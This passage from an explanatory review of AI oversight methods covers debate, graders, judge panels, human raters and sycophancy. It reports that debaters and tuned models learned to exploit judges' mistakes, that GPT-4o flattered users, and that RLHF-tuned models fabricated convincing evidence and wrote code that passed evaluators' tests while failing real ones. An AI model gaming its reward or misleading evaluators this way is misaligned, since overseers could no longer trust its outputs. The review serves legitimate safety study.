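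More accurate models tended to write traces that helped weak readers less. The correlation between accuracy and first-order transfer utility was −0.39, and controlling for trace length barely changed it. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was the third most accurate of the 12 models and the most useful to weak readers. Because the correlation compares finished models that differ in many ways, it doesn't measure the legibility tax, which is the accuracy a given model would lose if its developers trained it to write for weaker readers.

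Longer traces were generally more useful, with a correlation of 0.68 between length and first-order transfer utility. This is one reason to be careful about applying the results to people. OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second, wrote an average of 5,716 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, which a small model can read in full but a contractor can't read in 45 seconds. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors struggled with the comparison model partly because its solutions had become so long.

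An overseer usually has to judge a finished solution, so Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to say whether complete traces were right or wrong. On maths problems, when Phi-3-Mini flagged a trace as wrong, it was more often correct if the trace came from a model whose traces had high transfer utility. The rank correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers planted and 0.87 for the models' own errors. On the logic problems with planted errors, high transfer utility went with fewer false alarms, but the weak model didn't find more of the errors. On the science questions, no positive relationship remained after allowing for length. The researchers think this is because checking a scientific claim takes facts that a weak model lacks and can't work out from the trace. Clear writing would be of limited help to a human overseer who also lacked those facts.

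Current reward models don't seem to measure this kind of usefulness. Roytburg and colleagues scored traces with three of them and found that the scores had almost no relationship with first-order transfer utility among problems that every model had solved. This gives little reason to expect that training on such scores would make reasoning easier for weak readers to follow.

### Debaters chosen by a model and judged by people

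Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person or weaker model reads both sides and decides which answer is right. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tuned debaters on a model's judgements and then had people judge the debates.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge asks questions. The questions to be answered were about science fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, which the debaters could read but the judges could not. Debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked quotes that matched the text as verified.

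| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Each debater wrote 16 versions of an argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, which had neither the story nor the correct answer, picked the one it rated most persuasive. This tuning is a mild form of training on an automated judge's approval, and it did not change the debaters themselves.

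In tests with model judges, debaters that won more often also led judges to the right answer more often. This was true even when the judge was a different model from the one that had picked the arguments. But judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Optimising for approval therefore improved judges' accuracy only when an opponent contested the argument.

Verified quotes probably explain part of the benefit. Debaters tuned this way used more of them on average, and model judges did worse when debaters had to argue without quotes. A verified quote is useful to any judge who understands the question, so tuning that leads to more quotes should also help judges who took no part in it. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

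The results with people are harder to interpret. GPT-4-Turbo picked the arguments for both debate and consultancy, so the comparison shows that people can judge debates tuned for a model, but not whether the tuning made the debates easier to judge. Testing that would require a second group of people to judge unselected arguments. The human judges also had more experience than most overseers would. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people, kept the 21 who agreed best with each other and gave the best explanations, and had judges work through seven batches of questions before the final test.

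Later studies support parts of this result. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) had seven model judges assess debates among the same four models, and six of them ranked the debaters identically. The weakest judge could not tell the debaters apart. Agreement was fairly easy to reach because there were only four debaters and some were much stronger than others. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after consultancy.

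*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of debate with people. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. In the basic debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy did not improve accuracy. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, which makes this a harder test than Khan and colleagues' and may be why accuracy stayed much lower than in that study. Carro and colleagues confirm that debate can help people, but because they used Claude Opus 4.5 without selecting its arguments for persuasiveness, they don't test whether tuning debaters on a model judge helps people too.

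Debate made GPT-5.2 a more accurate judge, as it did people, raising its accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. But the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who tuned the debaters using Gemma's verdicts as the reward would have relied on a judge that debate made less accurate, which would not have been true with GPT-5.2.

Developers have begun to use debate in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate judged by weaker models as a source of rewards. It also cites a comparison of four oversight games, where success rates fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. Carro and colleagues describe two more studies from 2026. In one, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less exploitation of the reward than standard training on AI feedback. In the other, Wells and colleagues trained debaters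 with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy on maths problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

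## Models trained on one automated judge and graded by another

Debaters trained with a weak model as judge can learn to exploit its mistakes, and the same can happen with any scorer. If training on one scorer goes too far, the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. This is called overoptimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton described it for reward models in 2022. The training score rises whether or not quality improves, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

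### Why a second judge can expose overoptimisation

Suppose that judge $j$'s score for an output has three parts:

$$s_j = q + c + u_j$$

Here $q$ is the output's quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges make, such as overrating long answers, and $u_j$ is a quirk of judge $j$ alone, such as extra credit for bullet points. Training on judge 1 rewards all three. Judge 2 doesn't share judge 1's quirk, so the gain from bullet points disappears when judge 2 grades the same outputs.

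In an invented example, the three parts of judge 1's score vary independently across outputs and follow bell curves, with variances of 1 for quality, 0.5 for shared error and 0.5 for the quirk. If training favours outputs that judge 1 scores 2 points above average, those 2 points consist, on average, of 1 point of quality and half a point each of shared error and quirk. Judge 2 scores the same outputs 1.5 points above average. The developer can see from the two scores that a quarter of the gain was peculiar to judge 1, but not that a third of the remaining gain is shared error.

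Long training can widen the gap between the two judges' scores, because a model can often keep adding bullet points after its answers have little room left to improve. Judge 2's score may then fall while judge 1's keeps rising.

Even if the whole gain in score carries over to judge 2, judge 2 may approve of the outputs more without finding them more legible. Studies that regrade outputs with a second judge mostly compare scores and don't test whether judge 2 can tell right outputs from wrong ones, which the contractors had to do with solutions tuned for a small verifier.

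In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) report exploratory checks on health questions in which English answers to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish answers. The marking criteria were in English, and translating them into Spanish raised the Spanish answers' grades. A second judge with the same English criteria might well prefer the English answers too. Both judges would then favour answers that a patient who asked in Spanish might be unable to read.

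### The same answers under two graders

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. An automated judge read the rubric and the answer and gave one overall rating, which served as the reward. The researchers varied the judge and kept the rubrics the same.

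The researchers tested the copies on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers. Because GPT-4o-mini had also been a training judge and might have favoured the copies trained on its own ratings, they had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family, regrade the same answers with the same instructions.

| Judge used in training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | Drop |
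|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini together | 36.35 | 35.45 | 0.90 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 together | 34.68 | 32.18 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | 5.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | 1.95 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | 1.19 |

A single drop is hard to interpret because some judges are stricter than others. In separate training runs, GPT-4o-mini and a later DeepSeek model both rated 25,600 answers and disagreed strongly on about a quarter of them. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. One answer argued that doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although the rubric required the opposite. GPT-4o-mini rated this answer 4.99 out of 5, and the DeepSeek model rated it 1.96.

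If GLM-5.3-Flash were simply one point stricter than GPT-4o-mini, every copy would lose one point. Comparing two drops removes any strictness that affects both copies equally:

$$(33.54 - 28.47) - (33.81 - 33.15) = 5.07 - 0.66 = 4.41$$

When the grader changed from GPT-4o-mini to GLM-5.3-Flash, the copy trained on GPT-4o lost 4.41 points more than the copy trained on DeepSeek-V3.1. The gap between them grew from 0.27 points to 4.68.

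The copy trained on GPT-4o lost even more than the copy trained on GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-4o-mini had played no part in its training. The most likely reason is that the two judges come from the same company and reward similar things. A developer who grades with a model related to the training judge may therefore miss much of the problem. Answer length alone is a poor explanation for the losses. In a smaller test, the copy trained on DeepSeek-V3.1 kept nearly all of its score, even though its answers were longer on average than those from the copy trained on GPT-4o-mini (4,260 characters against 3,869).

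The comparison can't show which grader was right, since GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 might share biases. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error for the regraded scores. Their margins for the original scores are about one point either way and reflect the choice of prompts, not variation between training runs. They also report no GLM-5.3-Flash score for the untuned model, so readers can't calculate a transfer ratio.

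### Gains that a second judge confirmed

Other experiments found little sign that models had adapted to one judge's quirks. One of them, from *QUBRIC*, varied only the training judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader. It tested the models on hard general prompts and creative writing from ArenaHard, and on Chinese legal questions from PLawBench.

| Judge used in training | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal questions |
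|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

All three trained models improved by similar amounts. The model trained with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge came last or tied for last of the three when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading. It should have come first if each model had mainly learned its judge's quirks.

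The rubrics may explain the contrast with Liu and colleagues' result. *QUBRIC*'s judges answered yes or no to each criterion separately, and most criteria stated the fact to look for. Liu and colleagues' judges had to weigh everything and choose a single number, which leaves more room for taste. In *QUBRIC*'s tests, judges agreed with a reference judge more closely when a criterion contained everything they needed (0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than when they had to supply knowledge of their own (0.61). However, only 59 judgements were of the second kind, and the two studies also differed in their models and tasks.

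Lumer and colleagues found that rewriting their research agent's instructions produced a larger gain under an outside judge. The gain was 0.129 when Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 12 tasks, against 0.069 with the original judges from OpenAI. They call this a spot-check. The margin of error was about 0.028 in their main test of 500 tasks and would be roughly 0.18 with 12, so the two figures are compatible with the same gain or with none.

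The content of the tuned instructions is a better reason to expect the gain to carry over. They required the agent to put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim and check that the cited page supported it. On 100 tasks, a version with only such general rules recovered about 57% of the gain, though the margin of error included zero. One citation per claim would plausibly help any reader check a report, but nobody tested this with readers.

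The kind of feedback mattered too. The judges normally gave separate comments on whether links worked, whether sources were relevant and whether they supported the claims. When Lumer and colleagues replaced these comments with one overall number, the score rose by 0.040 under the scorer that guided the tuning but fell by 0.021 under the fixed scorer. Both changes are averages of only two runs.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions for a search engine and checked their result with two judges that had no part in training. Experts had graded about 100 rewordings and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric for an automated judge. The reward combined this judge's score with a measure of how well the search had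 worked.

A separate model then answered each question using the documents found, and the two new judges rated the answers without seeing the rubric. Training on the rubric as well as search results, rather than search results alone, raised the score from 0.637 to 0.648 with OpenCompass's judge and from 0.850 to 0.863 with Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B's scores were about 0.21 higher, roughly twenty times the gain from the rubric, but both judges ranked the model trained without the rubric last. They disagreed about which of three weights for the rubric was best.

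These gains are small, and Bansal and colleagues give no margins of error for them. The new judges saw only answers that another model had written, not the reworded questions, so wording that raised the training judge's scores could not directly affect theirs. The check is therefore a good test of whether the rewordings were useful, but a weak test of whether they exploited the training judge. Search results also improved on a measure that didn't depend on any judge, with an answer appearing among the top three documents for 74.0% of questions, up from 71.9%.

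### Stories scored by a reference judge

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tracked quality throughout training, which can show when overoptimisation sets in. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had more votes. It was right on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges to imitate it and used these to train models to write stories. At each step, the writing model produced two stories for a prompt, the small judge picked one, and training made stories like it more likely.

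Every ten training steps, the reference judge compared the writers' stories, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In one run, the writer and the judge that trained it had 4 billion parameters each, and that judge reasoned before giving a verdict. The writer's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the reference judge would prefer stories from the peak over those from step 460 about 85% of the time.

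When judges reasoned before grading, larger writer models peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter writer peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter writer around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training. Larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause.

A judge's accuracy on existing stories was also a poor guide to how well it worked in training. On human-written stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight comparisons, writers trained on the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak, and they lost less afterwards, an average of 60 points compared with 130. As training continues, a writer's stories differ more and more from those used to measure the judge's accuracy.

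The reference judge was not very independent, because every model in the study belonged to the Qwen3 family and the small judges were trained on the reference judge's verdicts. The reference judge also gave only verdicts, like the small judges that did better. When a larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of the best stories, it chose the story from the writer trained on verdict-only judges in 42 of them (52.5%, with an error range of 42% to 63%). The apparent advantage of verdict-only judges may therefore come partly from a bias they share with the reference judge.

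In one set-up, 94% of the stories from a highly rated writer opened with the same line. A judge that sees two stories at a time has little chance of noticing the repetition, though someone who read ten would notice it at once.

### What several judges can fix

Training on the average score of several judges makes it harder for a model to profit from any one judge's quirk. If the quirks are independent, averaging $K$ judges divides the variance they cause by $K$ but leaves the shared error untouched:

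$$\text{error variance} = \sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{K}$$

With the same invented variances as before, the effect is as follows. The outside judge in the last column makes the shared error too.

| Judges averaged in training | Share of the gain that is quality | Share of the gain an outside judge confirms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 57% | 86% |
| 4 | 62% | 92% |
| Very many | 67% | 100% |

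Adding judges to the panel improves quality, but with diminishing returns. As the panel grows, the outside judge eventually confirms the whole gain, even though a third of it is still error. As a panel gets better at removing individual judges' quirks, another judge of the same kind can reveal less about what is wrong.

Researchers tried panels of reward models before they tried panels of language models as judges. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining reward models reduced overoptimization. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (2023) also found a benefit, but some reward hacking remained. In 2024, Verga and colleagues found that a panel of smaller language models could grade better than one large model.

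Liu and colleagues trained models with pairs of judges. Averaging the rewards from Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a HealthBench score of 30.7, which was better than training with one of them alone (29.6) but worse than training with the other (33.8). The score rose to 34.7 when the researchers ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed, about 5% of the total. They gave each of these answers the average reward of the other answers to the same question, so that it had no influence on training.

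Their best system paired DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini and also gave more weight to whichever judge was more certain. They measured certainty by how widely a judge spread its probability over the five possible ratings:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance of the rating}}$$

A judge that puts all its probability on one rating has a weight of 1. A judge split evenly between 2 and 4 has a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. Using these weights alone gave a score of 33.0, slightly worse than using either judge alone, but combining them with the filter gave 36.4. The combined system scored only 0.90 points lower when GLM-5.3-Flash graded it and still came first, so its lead was not only due to GPT-4o-mini favouring a model trained on its own ratings.

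The filter probably works because strong disagreement is a sign that at least one judge has a large quirk. But if both judges overrate an answer for the same reason, they agree, and the filter keeps it. Liu and colleagues point out that the filter also discards cases where one judge spots a safety problem that the other misses.

Which cut-off for disagreement scores best may depend partly on chance differences between training runs. In a smaller test with the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, the score was 31.4 without a filter, 27.3 when the filter removed 2% of answers, 33.0 at 5% and 30.1 at 9%. There is no obvious reason why removing 2% would lower the score and removing 5% would raise it.

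Developers can also keep the panel out of training and use it only to check the result. Liu and colleagues describe work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on a single judge and used three judges from different families to look for signs that the model had exploited the training judge.

### Whether the judges are independent

Judges from different companies may not be independent, because language models learn from much the same text. The correction for repeated judgements by one person also applies to them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, as in the invented example, five judges give as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and a panel of any size gives no more than two would.

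Agreement among judges can't reveal errors they all make, so developers need a check from outside the panel. For *QUBRIC*, people checked 100 judgements, including ones where the automated judges agreed. Five judges each erred mostly in one direction. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 answers and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed 1 and wrongly failed 13. The second DeepSeek judge and Qwen3-235B also erred mostly on the lenient side, and the second Claude judge on the strict side. A panel that mixed lenient and strict judges could therefore cancel out some errors that three lenient judges would mostly leave uncorrected. However, the people saw the judges' verdicts and reasons before deciding, so they may have missed some shared mistakes.

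An answer key is a better check where one exists. Liu and colleagues also trained models on science questions and tested them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. The model trained with their best pair of judges answered 41.2% correctly, against 40.6% for the best single judge, and the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence for the clear advantage of several judges on HealthBench therefore comes from grades given by other automated judges.

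Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, show that a judge can also pass on a trait that never appears in the outputs it scores. They had small models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model, instructed or further trained to favour one animal, such as elephants. The reward for each list was the probability the judge assigned to it. The researchers did a second run with a judge that favoured a different animal, and measured which of the two animals each model favoured after training.

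Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of model, animals, type of list and type of judge, and excluded two because too few of the lists were valid. In 17 of the remaining 46, the trained models' preferences shifted towards their judges' animals, by a test designed to keep false discoveries to 5%. In two combinations, they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, and the shift disappeared. The shifts were small and rarely changed the answers the models gave. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%.

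When the judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers instead of animals, there was also a clear shift in six of twelve combinations by the end of training, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it.

The results offer some support for mixing judges built on different models. When the judge came from the other model family, or was a larger model of either family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any single combination. Those judges' favourite animals still affected how they scored lists, but they favoured different lists from the trained model's own copy, with a correlation of at most 0.12 between their preferences. The main overlap was in the syllable lists, where every judge tended to favour letters from its animal's name. Hidden preferences thus seem mostly specific to each judge, so a mixed panel should dilute them, except where the judges respond to the same visible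 cue.

The models were small and the reward was a probability rather than a considered rating, so the effect may differ with ordinary judges. Regrading the outputs with a second judge would be a poor way to detect it, because that judge would have only lists of numbers or syllables to grade. A developer who uses a copy of a model as its own judge would have to ask the trained model about something else, as Kim and Choi did when they asked about animals.

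## From paid raters to users, experts and researchers

A developer who tunes a model on people's ratings can check the result with other people, such as new contractors from the same agency, specialists in the subject, ordinary users or the researchers themselves. A gain in readability is most likely to carry over to the new contractors, because they have the most in common with the original raters.

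### New contractors from the same agencies

OpenAI ran such a test for InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. OpenAI screened applicants for how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. The contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.

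The researchers then hired raters from the same agencies who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the original contractors did. In the main test, the preference rate for the largest model was 85%.

The researchers also split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the training groups' choices and 69.6% of the left-out group's. Guessing would give 50%, so the models' advantage over guessing was about seven eighths as large for the left-out group. There was little room to do better with the training groups, because two contractors agreed only 72.6% of the time.

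This is a mild test because the raters came from the same agencies and followed the same instructions. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when they rated outputs for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a rating reflects the developer's priorities as well as the contractor's. Someone who has never read the instructions may have different priorities. The contractors also had only the prompt to help them guess what a customer wanted, and a new contractor would probably guess in a similar way. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that their method aligns the model mostly with their labelers and researchers.

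Both tests also measured preferences, so they show only that approval carried over within the pool.

### More raters or more ratings

Forty people are a small sample of everyone who might use a language model. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, study how well a reward model can predict the choices of people who supplied none of its training data. They imagine drawing $m$ raters at random from the population of users and asking each for $n$ comparisons. The reward model makes some average error on these comparisons, on a scale from 0 to 1, and some other average error over the whole population. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the two differ by no more than

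$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{W}{n}+B\right)}\right], \qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $W$ is how much the error varies between comparisons by the same rater, and $B$ is how much the average error varies between raters. As with repeated judgements by one observer, more comparisons per rater shrink the $W$ term but not the $B$ term, which only more raters can reduce.

The table applies the formula to 10,000 comparisons, with 95% confidence and the invented values $W = 0.04$ and $B = 0.01$.

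| Raters | Comparisons each | Largest likely difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, or roughly 800 for each of its forty contractors. By this reasoning, it would have learned more about unseen users by hiring a few hundred more contractors than by collecting many more rankings from the same forty.

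The formula gives a guaranteed upper limit on the difference for a reward model fixed in advance, so the actual difference is usually smaller. It also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people the developer cares about. If the raters are all contractors, their ratings may be little help in predicting how nurses would rate the same behaviour, even with 10,000 raters.

### Contractors compared with specialists and researchers

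Ziegler and colleagues faced this problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), when they tuned a model to write summaries that contractors from Scale AI liked. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the model mostly copied lines word for word from the document. The contractors seem to have relied on a quick check for accuracy, which copied sentences pass because they rarely misstate their source, even if they summarise it badly. Other hurried raters could easily take the same shortcut, but someone who needs a real summary would be disappointed.

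Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to have the people who rated a model in training also evaluate it. Good ratings from them show that the model has learned what they reward, but not that they reward the right things. The researchers made the same choice as the contractors in 46% of summary comparisons, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because even people who understand the task in the same way often disagree about similar outputs.

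The choice of raters can also change which system looks best. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues found that professional translators and crowd workers ranked machine translation systems differently. A developer who released the version crowd workers preferred might therefore give professional readers one they would rate lower.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares crowd workers with trained experts on 21 aspects of empathic communication. Agreement ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 aspects.

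Low agreement of this kind could be harmless or serious for tuning, depending on its cause. In a hypothetical case, one crowd rates generously, while another judges how kind the writer's intentions seem.

| Reply to someone who has lost their job | Experts | Generous crowd | Crowd that judges intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what happened and responds to the details | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Sympathises briefly, then gives advice | 3 | 4 | 4 |
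| Sends warm wishes and nothing else | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Tuning on the generous crowd's ratings would still favour the reply that experts prefer, since adding a point to every rating doesn't change the order. Tuning on the other crowd's ratings would favour the reply that experts like least. The study suggests that attention to perceived intent, rather than to what the words express, probably contributed to the crowd's higher ratings. If so, some of the disagreement was of the more serious kind, which changes the order of the replies.

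*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures how well AI assistants support people's agency, meaning their control over their own decisions. 468 crowd workers recruited on Prolific judged 900 assistant answers, with about five judgements per answer. A typical worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.320, while the agreement between the automated judge, OpenAI's o3, and the human average was 0.583. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they inspected cases where it and the workers disagreed. They suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time.

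Another possible explanation is that the researchers agreed with the criteria o3 was using because they had designed the benchmark, not because they were experts. Specialists who had no part in designing the benchmark would be a better check.

Specialists may also disagree with automated judges. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that a leading model without calibration agreed with an expert consensus far less than a calibrated judge did, and that repeatedly rewriting the model's instructions did not close the gap. It also argues that crowd workers can do simple jobs such as labelling images, but can't reliably judge health advice or the analysis of a geopolitical crisis. A second contractor is unlikely to notice an error if neither contractor has the knowledge needed to recognise it.

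### An update that users liked

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Before the release, it tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard evaluations looked good overall. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

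The trial users came from the same population as the people who received the update, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the failure. The wider group may well have liked the answers too, as the trial users did. The problem was that thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage patterns did not show whether the answers were good for the people who liked them. The expert testers instead had to judge whether the model behaved as OpenAI's published guidelines say it should.

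The case does not establish that training on user ratings caused the sycophancy, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

It is also weak evidence that expert testers are generally better judges than users. Some of them were more worried about tone and style, and their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. OpenAI does not say how many earlier updates turned out well despite testers' doubts, so outsiders cannot tell how often such doubts are false alarms. The company has since decided that it may block a release over testers' impressions even when the numbers look good.

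### A version of Llama 4 for a voting site

Also in April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a public site where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

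According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on the site, while the released version came 32nd. The site published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer, had more formatting and often used emoticons. When the site adjusted its ranking for features such as length and formatting, this version dropped to fifth.

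Visitors to the same site judged both versions, so the gap between second and 32nd place reflects a difference between the models rather than a failure of transfer to new raters. A rank earned by a customised version therefore does not apply to the model people can download. The case leaves open whether people who never vote on the site would also have preferred the experimental version. The drop to fifth does not settle how much of the approval was superficial either, since headings and lists can decorate an answer or make it easier to follow.

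Luck may also explain part of the experimental version's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. If a developer tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score will usually reflect luck as well as quality. To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. On the usual scale, a model with a 17-point lead wins only about 52% of direct comparisons, so a model can move several places with hardly any change in how people vote.

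Singh and colleagues did not have the private variants' final scores, so they can't say how much Meta gained by choosing among them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and also has models on the site.

Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena lists only publicly available models. If it collected votes for a model before release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers may still test several variants in private. The new votes reduce the effect of luck on the score, but they come from the same site, so they do not test whether other people would also approve of the model.

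### Approval without correctness

It is unclear from the GPT-4o and Llama 4 cases whether people misjudged the answers or simply liked them. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks with known answers. They compared the outputs of small models before and after RLHF on 250 questions about long passages and 250 programming problems. They hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers about passages. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and were not told which version of the model had written an output.

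| Task and source of the reward | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on earlier judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

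People had to say which of two answers to a question was right, so guessing would have made them wrong about half the time. In the first row, they were wrong more often than that.

Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three set-ups, so a few gullible people can't explain the results. Lack of effort can't explain them either, because people spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness in a further comparison, its correctness improved and its errors misled people far less often, so the problem lay in what the reward measured and not in reinforcement learning itself.

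The tuned models' mistakes were harder to spot. Their made-up evidence sounded more convincing, and they argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so people stopped trying to follow the code and relied on running tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for its problem, compared with 58.3% for the untuned model's attempt. Yet it passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas the untuned models' faulty programs typically failed the first test.

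The set-up with Chatbot Arena votes is the most informative about transfer because the votes came from visitors to a website, while the evaluators were Upwork workers who had supplied none of them. The evaluators' approval still rose by 9.4 percentage points, and they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. One would expect this combination of higher approval and lower legibility when a signal appeals to people in general but doesn't indicate whether an answer is right.

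Tuning can make faults harder to find for every rater who checks in the same way. In a hypothetical case, each rater runs three simple tests on a faulty program. Before tuning, each test has a 50% chance of exposing the fault. After tuning, the chance falls to 5% because the remaining faults appear mostly with large or unusual inputs.

| | One rater notices the fault | Most of five raters notice it |
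|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 88% | 98% |
| After tuning | 14% | 2% |

A majority vote amplifies the conclusion most raters are likely to reach, so five raters are better than one before tuning and worse than one afterwards. One engineer who tries a very large input could be more useful than all five.

A model may also behave differently towards different raters.

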